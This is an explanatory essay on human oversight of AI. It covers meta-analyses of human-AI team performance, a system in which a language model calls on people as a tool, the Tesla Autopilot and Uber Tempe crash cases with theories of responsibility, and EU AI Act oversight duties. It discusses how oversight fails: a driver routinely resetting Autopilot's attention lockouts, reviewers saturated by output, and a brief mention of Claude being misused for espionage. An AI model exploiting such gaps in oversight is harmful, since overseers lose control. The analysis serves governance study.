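The doctors' value for *b* isn't available. Only one of their 69 initially correct answers became wrong after a wrong suggestion, but the 69 seem to include questions that GPT-5 also got right. The team did worse than GPT-5 alone because the doctors left 93 wrong answers in place when GPT-5 had offered the right one. Keeping all 69 correct answers would not have made up for this, even if GPT-5 had been wrong on every one of those questions.

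These doctors lost points by trusting the AI too little, and radiologists have done the same. In a talk summarized in *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard described a study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. An AI model outperformed most of them, but its help did not improve their performance on average, because they gave its output too little weight.

### A hundred experiments

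Doctors are not unusual in this. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments that reported how well people alone, an AI alone and the two together performed. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, and their tasks ranged well beyond medicine. To compare results on different scales, they used *Hedges' g*, roughly the difference between two average scores divided by how widely individual scores vary.

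The teams did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the person and the AI (g = −0.23). The second figure slightly overstates the loss, because a member that got lucky in an experiment was more likely to count as the better one. This bias is probably too small to explain the whole loss.

The average combines two kinds of task with different results. The teams lost performance when people had to decide among fixed options (g = −0.27) and gained when people had to create something, such as a text or a picture (g = 0.19). The gain on creative tasks is based on only 34 results and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task is unlikely to be.

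Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work has routine parts that an AI can take over while the person supplies the ideas. In most of the decision experiments, by contrast, the person and the AI each produced a complete answer, and the person chose between them. Only three of the experiments assigned the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance.

It mattered even more who was better to begin with. Teams gained when the person was better than the AI (g = 0.46) and lost when the AI was better (g = −0.54). One experiment in the collection, which used the same design for several tasks, shows both patterns:

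| Task | Person | AI | Team | Team gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | −4 |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. That may be so, but the arithmetic of the last example allows a simpler explanation. Suppose that both tasks consist of yes-or-no questions with independent errors, and that in each task, when people disagree with the AI, they accept half of its correct answers (a = 0.5) and keep 90% of their own correct answers (b = 0.9). The team would score about 70% on the hotel reviews, which is below the AI's 73%, and about 86% on the birds, which is above the person's 81%.

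So the same stubbornness can help a team when the person is better than the AI at the task and harm it when she is worse. Stubbornness doesn't fully explain the 90% on the birds, so those participants may also have been better at judging the AI.

### Newer models and people who learn

The experiments in that collection mostly used older kinds of AI. The same researchers have since built a meta-analysis in which AI agents find new studies and extract the results. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports the findings as of 26 October 2026, from 420 papers on generative AI. The pattern is much the same, with teams doing better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better member (g = −0.35).

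Excluding a few unusual experiments shrinks the loss to −0.20 but doesn't eliminate it. The estimate depends on 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, a small part of the total. The agents could have introduced errors, and the authors checked only 30 papers at each stage. Since the collection includes only peer-reviewed work, most of it probably concerns models that companies have already replaced.

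Teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that this is only an association, but it fits the worked example, because a person who never reviews the AI's part can't overturn its correct answers. Rajpurkar proposed such a division for X-rays, in which the AI reads the cases it is confident about and doctors read the rest. Its success would depend on how well the AI's confidence predicts its accuracy.

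People may also need a chance to learn when the AI is wrong. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that only 10 included conditions in which participants learned the correct answers as they went. A typical participant answered about 30 questions in one session and never found out how often the AI had misled her.

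The estimated team gain was slightly positive when participants got feedback (g = 0.12) and negative when they didn't (g = −0.17). AI explanations were associated with a clear loss without feedback (g = −0.31) and a possible gain with it (g = 0.30). An explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing, so explanations may mainly help people who have learned from experience which ones to distrust.

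Berger and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is weak. No experiment in the collection varied only the feedback, and both positive figures are compatible with no gain. Feedback is also harder to provide in a hospital than in a laboratory, since a doctor may wait months to learn whether a diagnosis was right, or never find out.

### What the score leaves out

Some researchers think team gain is the wrong measure in medicine. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* argues that the relevant comparison is between doctors with and without AI, partly because regulations require human oversight (see the discussion of the EU AI Act below).

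A hospital deciding whether to buy an AI should look at augmentation if the law or good sense rules out letting the AI work alone. By that standard, the kidney specialists' improvement of about 20 points is a success. Team gain still matters because it shows how much better the diagnoses could have been with the same AI, and whether the person responsible for catching the AI's mistakes is adding mistakes of her own.

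Team gain counts every mistake equally, regardless of how much harm it does. In the worked example, suppose the person accepts 80% of the AI's correct answers and overrides 40% of its wrong ones. She changes 45 correct answers to wrong ones and corrects 30 wrong ones, so the team gain is −1.5 points. But if the mistakes she corrects are on average more than one and a half times as harmful as those she introduces, patients are better off with her on the team. For example, a doctor may improve care overall if she sometimes insists on an unnecessary blood test but reliably stops the AI from sending a heart attack patient home.

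### When the AI calls on the person

If people lose points by managing an AI that is better than they are, one remedy is to let the AI manage instead. In *Human Tool*, Tang, Peng and colleagues (2026) propose a system in which a language model divides up a task and calls on a person much as it would call a search engine. The day before the task, the person fills in a questionnaire about her abilities, knowledge and preferences, and which decisions need her approval. The model uses this profile to decide when to call on her.

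Tang and colleagues tested the idea with 32 people, who either planned trips or outlined stories. Each did one task with the new system and a similar one with an ordinary assistant, which left the person to lead. Both systems used GPT-4o. The travel plans were 86.7% accurate with the new system, compared with 72.7% with the ordinary assistant. Independent readers preferred the stories written with the new system, and participants found the writing less tiring.

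Nobody had GPT-4o plan the trips or outline the stories by itself, so we can't calculate the team gain. The results favour letting the model lead over letting the person lead, at least on 15-minute tasks, but they don't show that the team did better than the model would have alone.

Tang and colleagues say that "tool" describes only how the work is coordinated, and that people remain "the ultimate locus of value". The retargeting test partly supports them. If a traveller tells the system that she would rather save money than time, it will presumably plan a cheaper trip just as competently, so part of the goal comes from her answer. Another part came from the experimenters, who supplied the destinations and budgets and scored the plans against a fixed set of constraints.

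But the model decides what to ask. A traveller who would prefer the train may never say so if the model asks only which flight she wants. She could interrupt, but some participants felt "carried along" by the system's guidance, and Tang and colleagues suggest adding checkpoints to give users more control. In freestyle chess, Cramton and Stephen could decide when to consult an engine and whether to believe it.

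The arrangement is riskier when the person must also oversee the model. If the model passes work to her only when its confidence is low, she can correct mistakes in that work but may never see the ones it makes with high confidence. To catch those, she has to be able to inspect and stop any of the model's work, whether or not it was passed to her.

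## A driver and Autopilot: how a jury divided the blame in Benavides v. Tesla

When an AI system fails under human oversight, a court may have to divide the blame between the overseer and the company that built the system. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami did this in *Benavides v. Tesla*, a lawsuit over a crash that killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The jury held the driver, George McGee, 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025).

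McGee was using Autopilot, Tesla's driving assistant. It combines cruise control, which holds a set speed but slows to stay behind any vehicle ahead, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. Engineers class Autopilot as Level 2 on a standard scale of driving automation, which means the driver still has to watch the road and be ready to steer or brake at any moment.

### The crash on Card Sound Road

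Judge Beth Bloom's pretrial *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) sets out the facts that the two sides largely agreed on. On 25 April 2019, McGee was driving his Model S along Card Sound Road, a two-lane country road near his home in Key Largo. The cruise control would have kept him to 45 mph, but he pressed the accelerator and reached 62 while Autosteer kept steering. About 66 seconds before the crash, the dashboard displayed a message that the cruise control would not brake while he overrode it.

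Then he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The road ended at a T-junction with a stop sign. The car went straight through and hit the side of a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck the couple. McGee later agreed that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, a distance the car would cover in about 11 seconds at 62 mph.

The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it gave no audible warning and did not apply its emergency brakes. Autopilot switched off 1.65 seconds before the impact, with only a visual alert.

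Tesla also had a record of McGee's inattention. Autopilot sounds warnings when a driver doesn't seem to be holding the wheel, and locks him out if he keeps ignoring them. Tesla calls this a "strikeout". McGee had 23 strikeouts in the three months he owned the car. He often cleared them by pulling over, shifting into Park and back into Drive, and turning Autopilot on again. On the drive that ended in the crash, he had already had one strikeout and was one warning away from another.

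McGee testified that he knew it was his job to watch the road and that the car would not stop for signs. But he said he had expected it to stop for a parked car.

### What each side argued

Bloom dismissed two of the four claims. The jury heard the other two, that Autopilot's design was defective and that Tesla had failed to warn drivers properly. Florida has two tests for a defective design, and WSHB, a law firm that defends companies, explains that plaintiffs may use either. Under the first, a design is defective if the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the second, jurors weigh the product's risks against its benefits and consider whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk.

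The plaintiffs alleged three design defects. Tesla (2025) answered each of them in a motion after the trial:

| Alleged defect | Plaintiffs' argument | Tesla's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot worked on the wrong roads | The manual said Autosteer was only for highways and limited-access roads, but the software let McGee use it on Card Sound Road | Only one 2019 car, a Cadillac built for hands-free driving, used a map to limit where its system worked |
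| It didn't make drivers pay attention | It checked for hands on the wheel, not eyes on the road | Only four cars then had a camera for this, and McGee's hands were on the wheel for the last 20 seconds |
| It didn't warn or brake | The car had detected the Tahoe | No 2019 car could have stopped in these conditions, and braking for objects outside the lane would cause false alarms |

Tesla added that the detection came from a "shadow mode", which collected data for developing future features and could neither steer nor brake.

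Tesla argued more broadly that McGee alone caused the crash. He knew the road, and on dozens of earlier trips the car had stopped at that sign only because he pressed the brake. According to Stempel (2025), Bloom had considered McGee's admissions before the trial and thought they did not automatically make him solely responsible, particularly because he expected Autopilot to avoid the collision.

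One of the plaintiffs' own experts, Mary Cummings, weakened their case on causation by conceding that she couldn't know whether McGee would have used his phone if the car had not had Autopilot. Her concession weakens the argument about which roads Autopilot worked on more than the argument about warnings, because a loud alarm might have made McGee look up regardless of why he had looked down. Tesla's manual gave the collision warning a range of up to 525 feet, which McGee covered in just under six seconds. The parties disputed whether Tesla could reasonably have designed the alarm to sound for a vehicle parked outside the lane.

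The jury reached its verdict in less than a day. According to the Washington Post's *Tesla ordered to pay $243 million in damages* (2025), jurors blamed the technology for enabling McGee to take his eyes off the road and for failing to warn him that the road was ending.

### How 33% became $243 million

Reuters (2025) reports that the jury set the compensatory damages, which are meant to make up for the harm, at $129 million. Tesla has to pay 33% of this:

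| In millions of dollars | Full damages | Tesla's 33% | McGee's 67% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benavides Leon's estate | 59.0 | 19.5 | 39.5 |
| Angulo | 70.0 | 23.1 | 46.9 |
| Total | 129.0 | 42.6 | 86.4 |

In Florida, a defendant generally pays only its own percentage of the damages. Fortune (2025) reports that the plaintiffs had sued McGee separately and settled, so he was not a defendant in this case. Nobody therefore owes his $86.4 million share under this judgment, and the plaintiffs keep whatever he paid in the settlement.

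The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. McGee's share of the fault does not reduce this sum, so punitive damages make up 82% of what Tesla owes. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* says Tesla had reportedly turned down a $60 million settlement offer before the trial.

Tesla argues that its 33% share of the blame should limit the punitive damages too. It cites a Florida cap of three times the compensatory damages. Applied to the full $129 million, the cap would be $387 million, well above the punitive damages the jury awarded. But Tesla says the cap applies only to its share of the compensatory damages, which would reduce the punitive damages to about $128 million and the total to about $170 million. It also argues that the US Constitution limits the punitive damages to the amount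 of that share, for a total of about $85 million.

In August 2025 Tesla asked Bloom to throw out the verdict or order a new trial. According to Condon's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025), the company argued in part that references to its chief executive, Elon Musk, had misled the jury. Bloom refused, writing that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

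Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia support Tesla and want the court to overturn the verdict or at least apply the cap (快科技, *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决*, 2026). Business groups told the court that the verdict could stifle new products (Kang, *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say*, 2026). An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replied that liability encourages companies to make safer products (Curley, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*, 2026). On 9 November 2026 Tesla was still urging the court to vacate the verdict (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026).

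### The test car in Tempe

An earlier death had a very different legal outcome. On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk. Unlike Autopilot, Uber's software did all the driving along a mapped route. A safety operator in the driver's seat had to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

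The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, reconstructed the last seconds in NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected Herzberg, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | The classification switched between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle |
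| 1.5 | The software classified her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | It classified her as a bicycle directly in the car's path, and a one-second delay began |
| 0.2 | The delay ended, an alert sounded and the car began to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | The operator took the wheel |

Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it stopped using her earlier positions, so it kept predicting that she would stay still or travel along the next lane and did not detect that she was crossing.

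Uber deliberately built in the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard or the operator time to take over, but the software did not alert her that it had begun. The larger failure was in the four seconds before the delay, because by the time it began the car could no longer stop in time. At 43 mph, with the hardest braking the software allowed, the car needed about 27 metres and had about 22. Braking hard would still have made the impact less severe, but Uber had not designed the software to brake hard for that purpose alone.

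The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and back up about one second before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least reduce the force of the impact.

Uber had also turned off Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking during automated driving. According to Fortune (2019), Uber had cut the number of operators per car from two to one less than five months earlier, and the unit running the tests had no separate safety division. A camera filmed the operators, but Uber rarely checked whether they were following the rules.

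The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It said Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to deal with their complacency. It also listed Herzberg's decision to cross there and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing as contributing causes. The agency does not assign blame, and the law bars using its reports in lawsuits for damages.

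In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. In 2020 another prosecutor charged the operator with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family, so no jury divided the blame between the company and the operator. The outcome differs from Tesla's partly because the operator's case was criminal, and a criminal court decides whether the accused is guilty without assigning percentages of blame.

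### Three accounts of responsibility

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that nobody may be responsible for what a learning machine does. He held that people can be responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can predict and control it well enough. As a machine keeps learning, its maker may lose control of it without its user gaining control. Society then has to give up such machines or accept harms for which it can't fairly blame anyone.

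Neither crash is a clear example of this gap. Uber's software may have learned from data how to recognize objects, but Uber chose the rule for discarding their history and the one-second delay. Tesla likewise chose which detections could trigger the brakes. Engineers could have foreseen that these choices would sometimes fail.

Critics of Matthias often object that a company can be responsible for releasing an unpredictable machine even if it couldn't foresee the particular harm, just as a dog's owner may be responsible for a bite she didn't expect. Matthias's defenders can reply that this justifies making the company pay for the harm, but not blaming anyone for it. That reply has some force if the company took every reasonable precaution, but not if it turned off a working emergency brake.

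In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worries that blame for an automated system's failure can wrongly fall on the nearest person, who had limited control over what happened. She calls this person a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that crumples in a collision. A car's crumple zone protects the people inside, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology and its makers from blame. Her examples include the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009.

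The legal outcome in Tempe fits this description closely, since only the operator was convicted. McGee fits it less well, because he controlled the car's speed and the jury still held Tesla partly responsible despite his recklessness. The victims were bystanders, which may have mattered. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* contrasts the case with the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, in which the driver had been drinking and the jury found Tesla not to blame.

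But even the operator in Tempe could have braked, and nobody made her watch a television show. Elish's account can meet this objection if limited control includes the limits of human attention. People monitoring a machine become less watchful when they rarely have to intervene, and the NTSB called the operator's long distraction a typical effect of this. Uber could have planned for it. We can therefore think the operator was at fault and still object that she alone took the legal blame. Elish's account lacks a way to tell how much blame the nearest person deserves.

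Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven offer a standard for judging the whole system of people and machines in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They propose two conditions:

- *Tracking*: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- *Tracing*: at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do, and understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

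Both cars failed the tracking condition. Uber's engineers surely wanted the car to avoid pedestrians, but the software could predict that someone would cross outside a crosswalk only as long as it kept classifying her as a pedestrian. In Key Largo, the car detected a pedestrian but did not brake, though it did respond to McGee's foot on the accelerator.

It is less clear whether the tracing condition is met. It may be, because Tesla's engineers knew Autopilot's limits and McGee knew he was responsible for the driving. But the engineers weren't in the car, and McGee misunderstood what Autopilot would do about a parked vehicle. In the Tempe crash, the NTSB found that the operator's knowledge of the system was not a factor, which suggests that we can trace the outcome to her. It is less clear that we can trace it to anyone at Uber, since the NTSB says the company did not adequately recognize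 the risk of complacency. But recognizing that risk was part of Uber's job, so its failure to do so would be an odd reason to excuse it.

Critics also ask whose reasons a system should track when reasons conflict. McGee wanted to go faster, but he presumably also didn't want to hurt anyone. To address this problem, Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio in 2020 arranged reasons on a scale from immediate ones, such as an intention to accelerate, to more distant ones, such as society's interest in safe roads. The scale makes such conflicts easier to describe, but someone still has to decide when a car should overrule its driver. Tesla said no ordinary consumer would expect a car to stop while the driver was pressing the accelerator, but the plaintiffs said this car should have braked anyway.

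### What the percentages measure

None of these accounts produces a figure such as 33%. To reach one, jurors decide whether each party breached a duty and whether that breach helped cause the harm, and then compare the parties' fault. McGee's breach was careless driving. Tesla's was selling a car with a defective design or inadequate warnings, which it had done before McGee ever got on the road. How much of the driving each party did is a separate matter:

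| | Card Sound Road | Tempe |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | McGee | Uber's software |
| Steering | Autosteer, until Autopilot switched off 1.65 seconds before impact | Uber's software, until 0.02 seconds before impact |
| Duty to watch the road | McGee | The operator |
| Legal outcome | McGee 67%, Tesla 33% | Operator convicted, Uber not charged |

In Tempe, the court convicted a person who had done almost none of the driving, because she had a duty to watch and intervene. If blame had followed control of the car, nearly all of it would have fallen on the company whose software was driving.

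We can also change the duties without changing the driving. Suppose Tesla had not known about McGee's 23 strikeouts and had never exaggerated what its cars could do. The Model S could still have gone down Card Sound Road in exactly the same way, with McGee's foot on the accelerator and the software steering, but the jury might well have given Tesla a smaller share of the blame.

Causation alone doesn't produce the 67–33 split either. If the crash required both McGee's distraction and a defect in the car, removing either one would have prevented all of the harm, so the removal test can't divide it between McGee and Tesla. The jury has to assign shares that add up to 100%, so it also weighs how seriously each party fell short.

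Two juries could therefore agree on every movement of the car and still choose different percentages. Tesla's 33% also doesn't mean that a better Autopilot would prevent a third of such crashes. If an alarm had made McGee look up and brake in time, it would have prevented this crash entirely.

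## The EU AI Act: who must oversee a model, the system built on it and its use

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, assigns duties before anyone is hurt, whereas the jury in *Benavides* divided the blame after a crash. To assign these duties, the Act distinguishes a trained model from the system built on it, and the companies that make them from the organization that uses the system.

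### Models, systems, providers and deployers

Article 3, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, recommendations, decisions or other outputs "for explicit or implicit objectives". Nobody has to show where the objective is stored, so Claudius's shop would count as an AI system whether its aim came from the prompt or the weights.

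A *general-purpose AI model* is one that can do a wide range of tasks competently and that companies can build into many different systems. The Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and be an AI system itself, since it usually has some kind of interface. So the model and its scaffold usually make up the system together.

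A *provider* develops a model or system, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name. A *deployer* uses a system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. One company can be the model's provider, the system's provider and the deployer at once.

| Role | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | Document the model, inform companies that build on it, have a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training content |
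| Provider of a model with systemic risk | Also test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from cyberattacks |
| Provider of a high-risk system | Design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use |
| Deployer of a high-risk system | Appoint competent overseers, monitor the system, suspend its use if it may be dangerous |

A *systemic risk* is a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model is one of these if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). *High-risk* systems include those used in hiring or education and those built into certain regulated products.

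Articles 53 and 55 require model providers to run tests, write documentation, put safeguards in place and file reports. Providers don't have to assign someone to watch the model at work with the power to stop it. The Act requires that kind of oversight only for high-risk systems, in Articles 14 and 26.

### A diagnostic assistant in a hospital

Suppose a software firm pays to use another company's language model. The firm writes instructions for the model, connects it to patients' records and gives it a memory, but doesn't change the weights. It sells the result under its own name as an assistant that suggests diagnoses, and a hospital buys it.

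The company that trained the model is the model's provider, and the firm is the system's provider. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe almost exactly this arrangement. The hospital is the deployer. Its doctors aren't deployers, because they use the assistant under the hospital's authority, but a doctor who used it in her own practice would be.

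The assistant is probably a high-risk system. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, a political agreement in May 2026 confirmed that medical devices with AI can fall under the high-risk rules as well as medical device law. The assistant isn't exempt from these rules just because a doctor always makes the final decision. Arthur Cox, another law firm, reports that the Commission's draft guidelines reject this argument because a person's involvement doesn't change what the system is for.

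Article 26 requires the hospital to appoint an overseer with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give her the support she needs. But the firm largely determines what she can do. Better training won't help her much if the assistant shows a diagnosis without the test results behind it. Article 14 requires the firm to supply the assistant in a form that lets her understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, disregard or reverse what it suggests, and stop it "in a safe state". The firm can build the measures that make this possible into the assistant or specify them for the hospital to carry out.

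The model's developer doesn't appoint anyone, but under Article 25 it must make a written agreement with the firm that specifies the information, technical access and other help the firm needs to comply with the Act. If the developer neglects its duties, the firm can complain to the Commission, which opened a complaints channel for downstream providers on 31 July 2026.

Two public authorities may be involved as well. The Commission's AI Office enforces the rules for general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements on 2 August* (2026), it also enforces the Act's bans and transparency rules for systems that come from the same company as the model inside them. National authorities enforce those rules for most other systems. In the hospital's case, the AI Office enforces the rules for the model, and a national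 authority enforces those for the assistant. If the model's developer had also supplied the assistant, the AI Office would enforce the rules for both.

### How the hospital could become the provider

The hospital can take over the firm's role, perhaps without meaning to. Article 25 lists three ways in which this can happen:

- It puts its own name on a high-risk system, although a contract may allocate the duties differently.
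- It makes a *substantial modification*, which is a change that the original provider didn't plan for in its assessment and that affects compliance or alters the purpose. For example, the hospital's engineers might let the assistant order drugs as well as suggest diagnoses.
- It gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose, for instance by setting up a general chatbot to diagnose patients.

The original provider then stops being the provider of that system, but it must help the new provider. Amendments from July 2026 specify that this help can include technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing. The original provider doesn't have to give any of this help if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A hospital that ignores such a notice could take on all the duties of a provider without the documents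 it needs to fulfil them.

The rule about purposes resembles the retargeting test, since duties can move to whoever gives the system a new target. But under the Act, the target is the *intended purpose*, which Article 3 defines as the use the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documentation. If training had left the assistant with a tendency to agree with whatever the doctor already thinks, much as Claudius gave in to its customers, its intended purpose would still be accurate diagnosis. The tendency might show that the system is defective, but it wouldn't change who the provider is.

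The outcome is less clear if the developer replaces the model with a newer version while the hospital is using the assistant. The replacement is a substantial modification if the new model behaves differently enough to affect compliance, unless the firm planned for such updates in its assessment. Article 25 treats any "other third-party" who makes a substantial modification as the provider, which could in principle include the model's developer. It would be strange to make the developer the provider of a hospital product it has never examined. The firm seems a better candidate because it chose to rely on a model that someone else could replace. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification and supply-chain responsibilities, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026).

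### Training compute and the scaffold

Someone can also become the provider of the model itself by modifying it. The European Commission thinks this should happen only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication, it compares the computation used to train the original model, C, with the computation used for the modification, M. The modifier counts as a provider if

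M > C ÷ 3

Suppose training the original model took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, making the threshold 10²⁵. If the firm trains the model further on medical texts using 10²² operations, a thousandth of the threshold, it doesn't become the model's provider. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently reach the threshold.

Developers often keep C secret. If the firm doesn't know C and can't estimate it, the guidelines replace it with a standard figure, which is 10²⁵ for models with systemic risk and 10²³ for other general-purpose models. With the model in the example, a modification that took 5 × 10²⁴ operations would exceed a third of the standard figure but not a third of the true one. Oddly, the firm would then become the provider only if it didn't know C and couldn't estimate it.

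A scaffold requires no training, so M is zero. The guidelines count computation used to adjust the model's weights and, for models with systemic risk, to improve the model in other ways before release, such as by generating training data. They don't appear to count running the finished model for longer or keeping its reasoning between steps. By this test, building the harness that gave GPT-6 Astra a near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 would not make the builder the model's provider.

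A firm that only builds a scaffold can be fairly confident that it isn't the model's provider, even if the scaffold significantly changes what the model can do. The guidelines discuss modifying a model separately from building it into a system, and a scaffold leaves the weights unchanged. The European Commission's *General FAQ* also states the rule more strictly, saying that modifiers become providers "specifically" when they exceed one-third. However, the one-third figure is only an indication and the guidelines aren't binding, so a court could take a different view.

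This is reasonable because training compute is relatively easy to estimate, while capability is hard to measure, though the Commission admits that compute is an imperfect substitute. A firm that writes instructions for someone else's model also can't document how that model was trained. The scaffold is still regulated, because the firm is the provider of the system.

The Act is weakest on powerful systems that aren't high-risk. An agent that writes and runs computer programs, for example, may be subject only to the Act's bans and transparency rules. If a new scaffold makes such an agent much more capable, the duty to assess any systemic risk stays with the model's provider, who may never have seen the scaffold. The Commission's guidelines transfer duties to people who make large-scale modifications to a model, partly because the original provider can't reasonably foresee how those modifications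 will change the systemic risk. The provider can't reasonably foresee the effects of some scaffolds either, yet no duty to assess that risk passes to the people who build them.

The Act deals with this mainly by requiring the developer to anticipate risks. Under Article 55, the developer must test the model with state-of-the-art methods and assess risks that may come from the model's use as well as its development. Article 55 doesn't mention scaffolds, but the European Commission says that a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive when it designates a model as having systemic risk. The Commission also points to several passages on autonomous capabilities and agentic use in the Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply.

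A test is hard to call state of the art if it leaves out the tools and memory that customers will add. The developer can't try every scaffold, and the best one may not exist yet, but it could test the model in the strongest scaffold it can build, allow a margin for better ones, and repeat the tests as scaffolds improve. Under the guidelines, the developer is already expected to assess systemic risks throughout the model's life.

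### Dates

The rules for models apply well before the rules for human overseers. The EU postponed the high-risk rules through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the Digital Omnibus on AI, published on 24 July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains which new date applies to which systems.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of general-purpose model providers |
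| 2 August 2026 | Commission can enforce those duties with fines; transparency rules begin |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI that generates non-consensual sexual content or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models released before 2 August 2025 to comply |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring and education |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for systems built into regulated products |

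If the diagnostic assistant is a medical device, the last date applies. Until then, the AI Act doesn't require the hospital to appoint an overseer for it, although other laws may.

### How much one overseer can check

Appointing an overseer achieves little if she has too much to review. Suppose the assistant produces 400 assessments a day and a doctor needs six minutes to check each one properly. Checking them all would take 40 hours, or five doctors working eight-hour shifts. A single doctor working one shift would have 72 seconds for each assessment.

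She could instead check 80 assessments properly and leave the rest. If four of the 400 contain a dangerous mistake and she picks her 80 at random, she will miss an average of 3.2 of those mistakes a day, even if she recognizes every mistake she sees. Choosing the riskiest cases would work better if she or the software can identify them.

The Act doesn't set a general limit on this workload. Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system "effectively", with measures that match its risks and autonomy. Article 26 requires the hospital to support its overseer, which could reasonably include providing enough time. The Act gives a number only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work.

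As systems produce more, reviewers fall further behind. Reid and colleagues list oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the failures that can affect groups of agents. They also explain why the problem differs between fields. Running software often reveals mistakes quickly and lets a program do some of the reviewing, but in law a qualified person has to judge the work. Medicine is probably closer to law, since no program can run a diagnosis to see whether it is right.

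Article 14 also says the overseer must be able to stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The Act doesn't warn about trusting a system too little, which is the mistake the kidney specialists who worked with GPT-5 mostly made. An overseer who has heard only about automation bias might reject more of the assistant's correct suggestions. The article also requires that she understand the system's "capacities and limitations". This is more useful if the hospital takes it to mean that she should know when the assistant is more reliable than she is.

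### Who can see the aim of the whole

An overseer may check every step without seeing what the steps are for. In 2025, people used Anthropic's Claude to run an espionage campaign. These users knew the campaign's aim, but requiring users to appoint an overseer does not protect against those who want to do harm. Anthropic had a reason to stop the campaign, but it had to infer the aim from the requests that reached its model.

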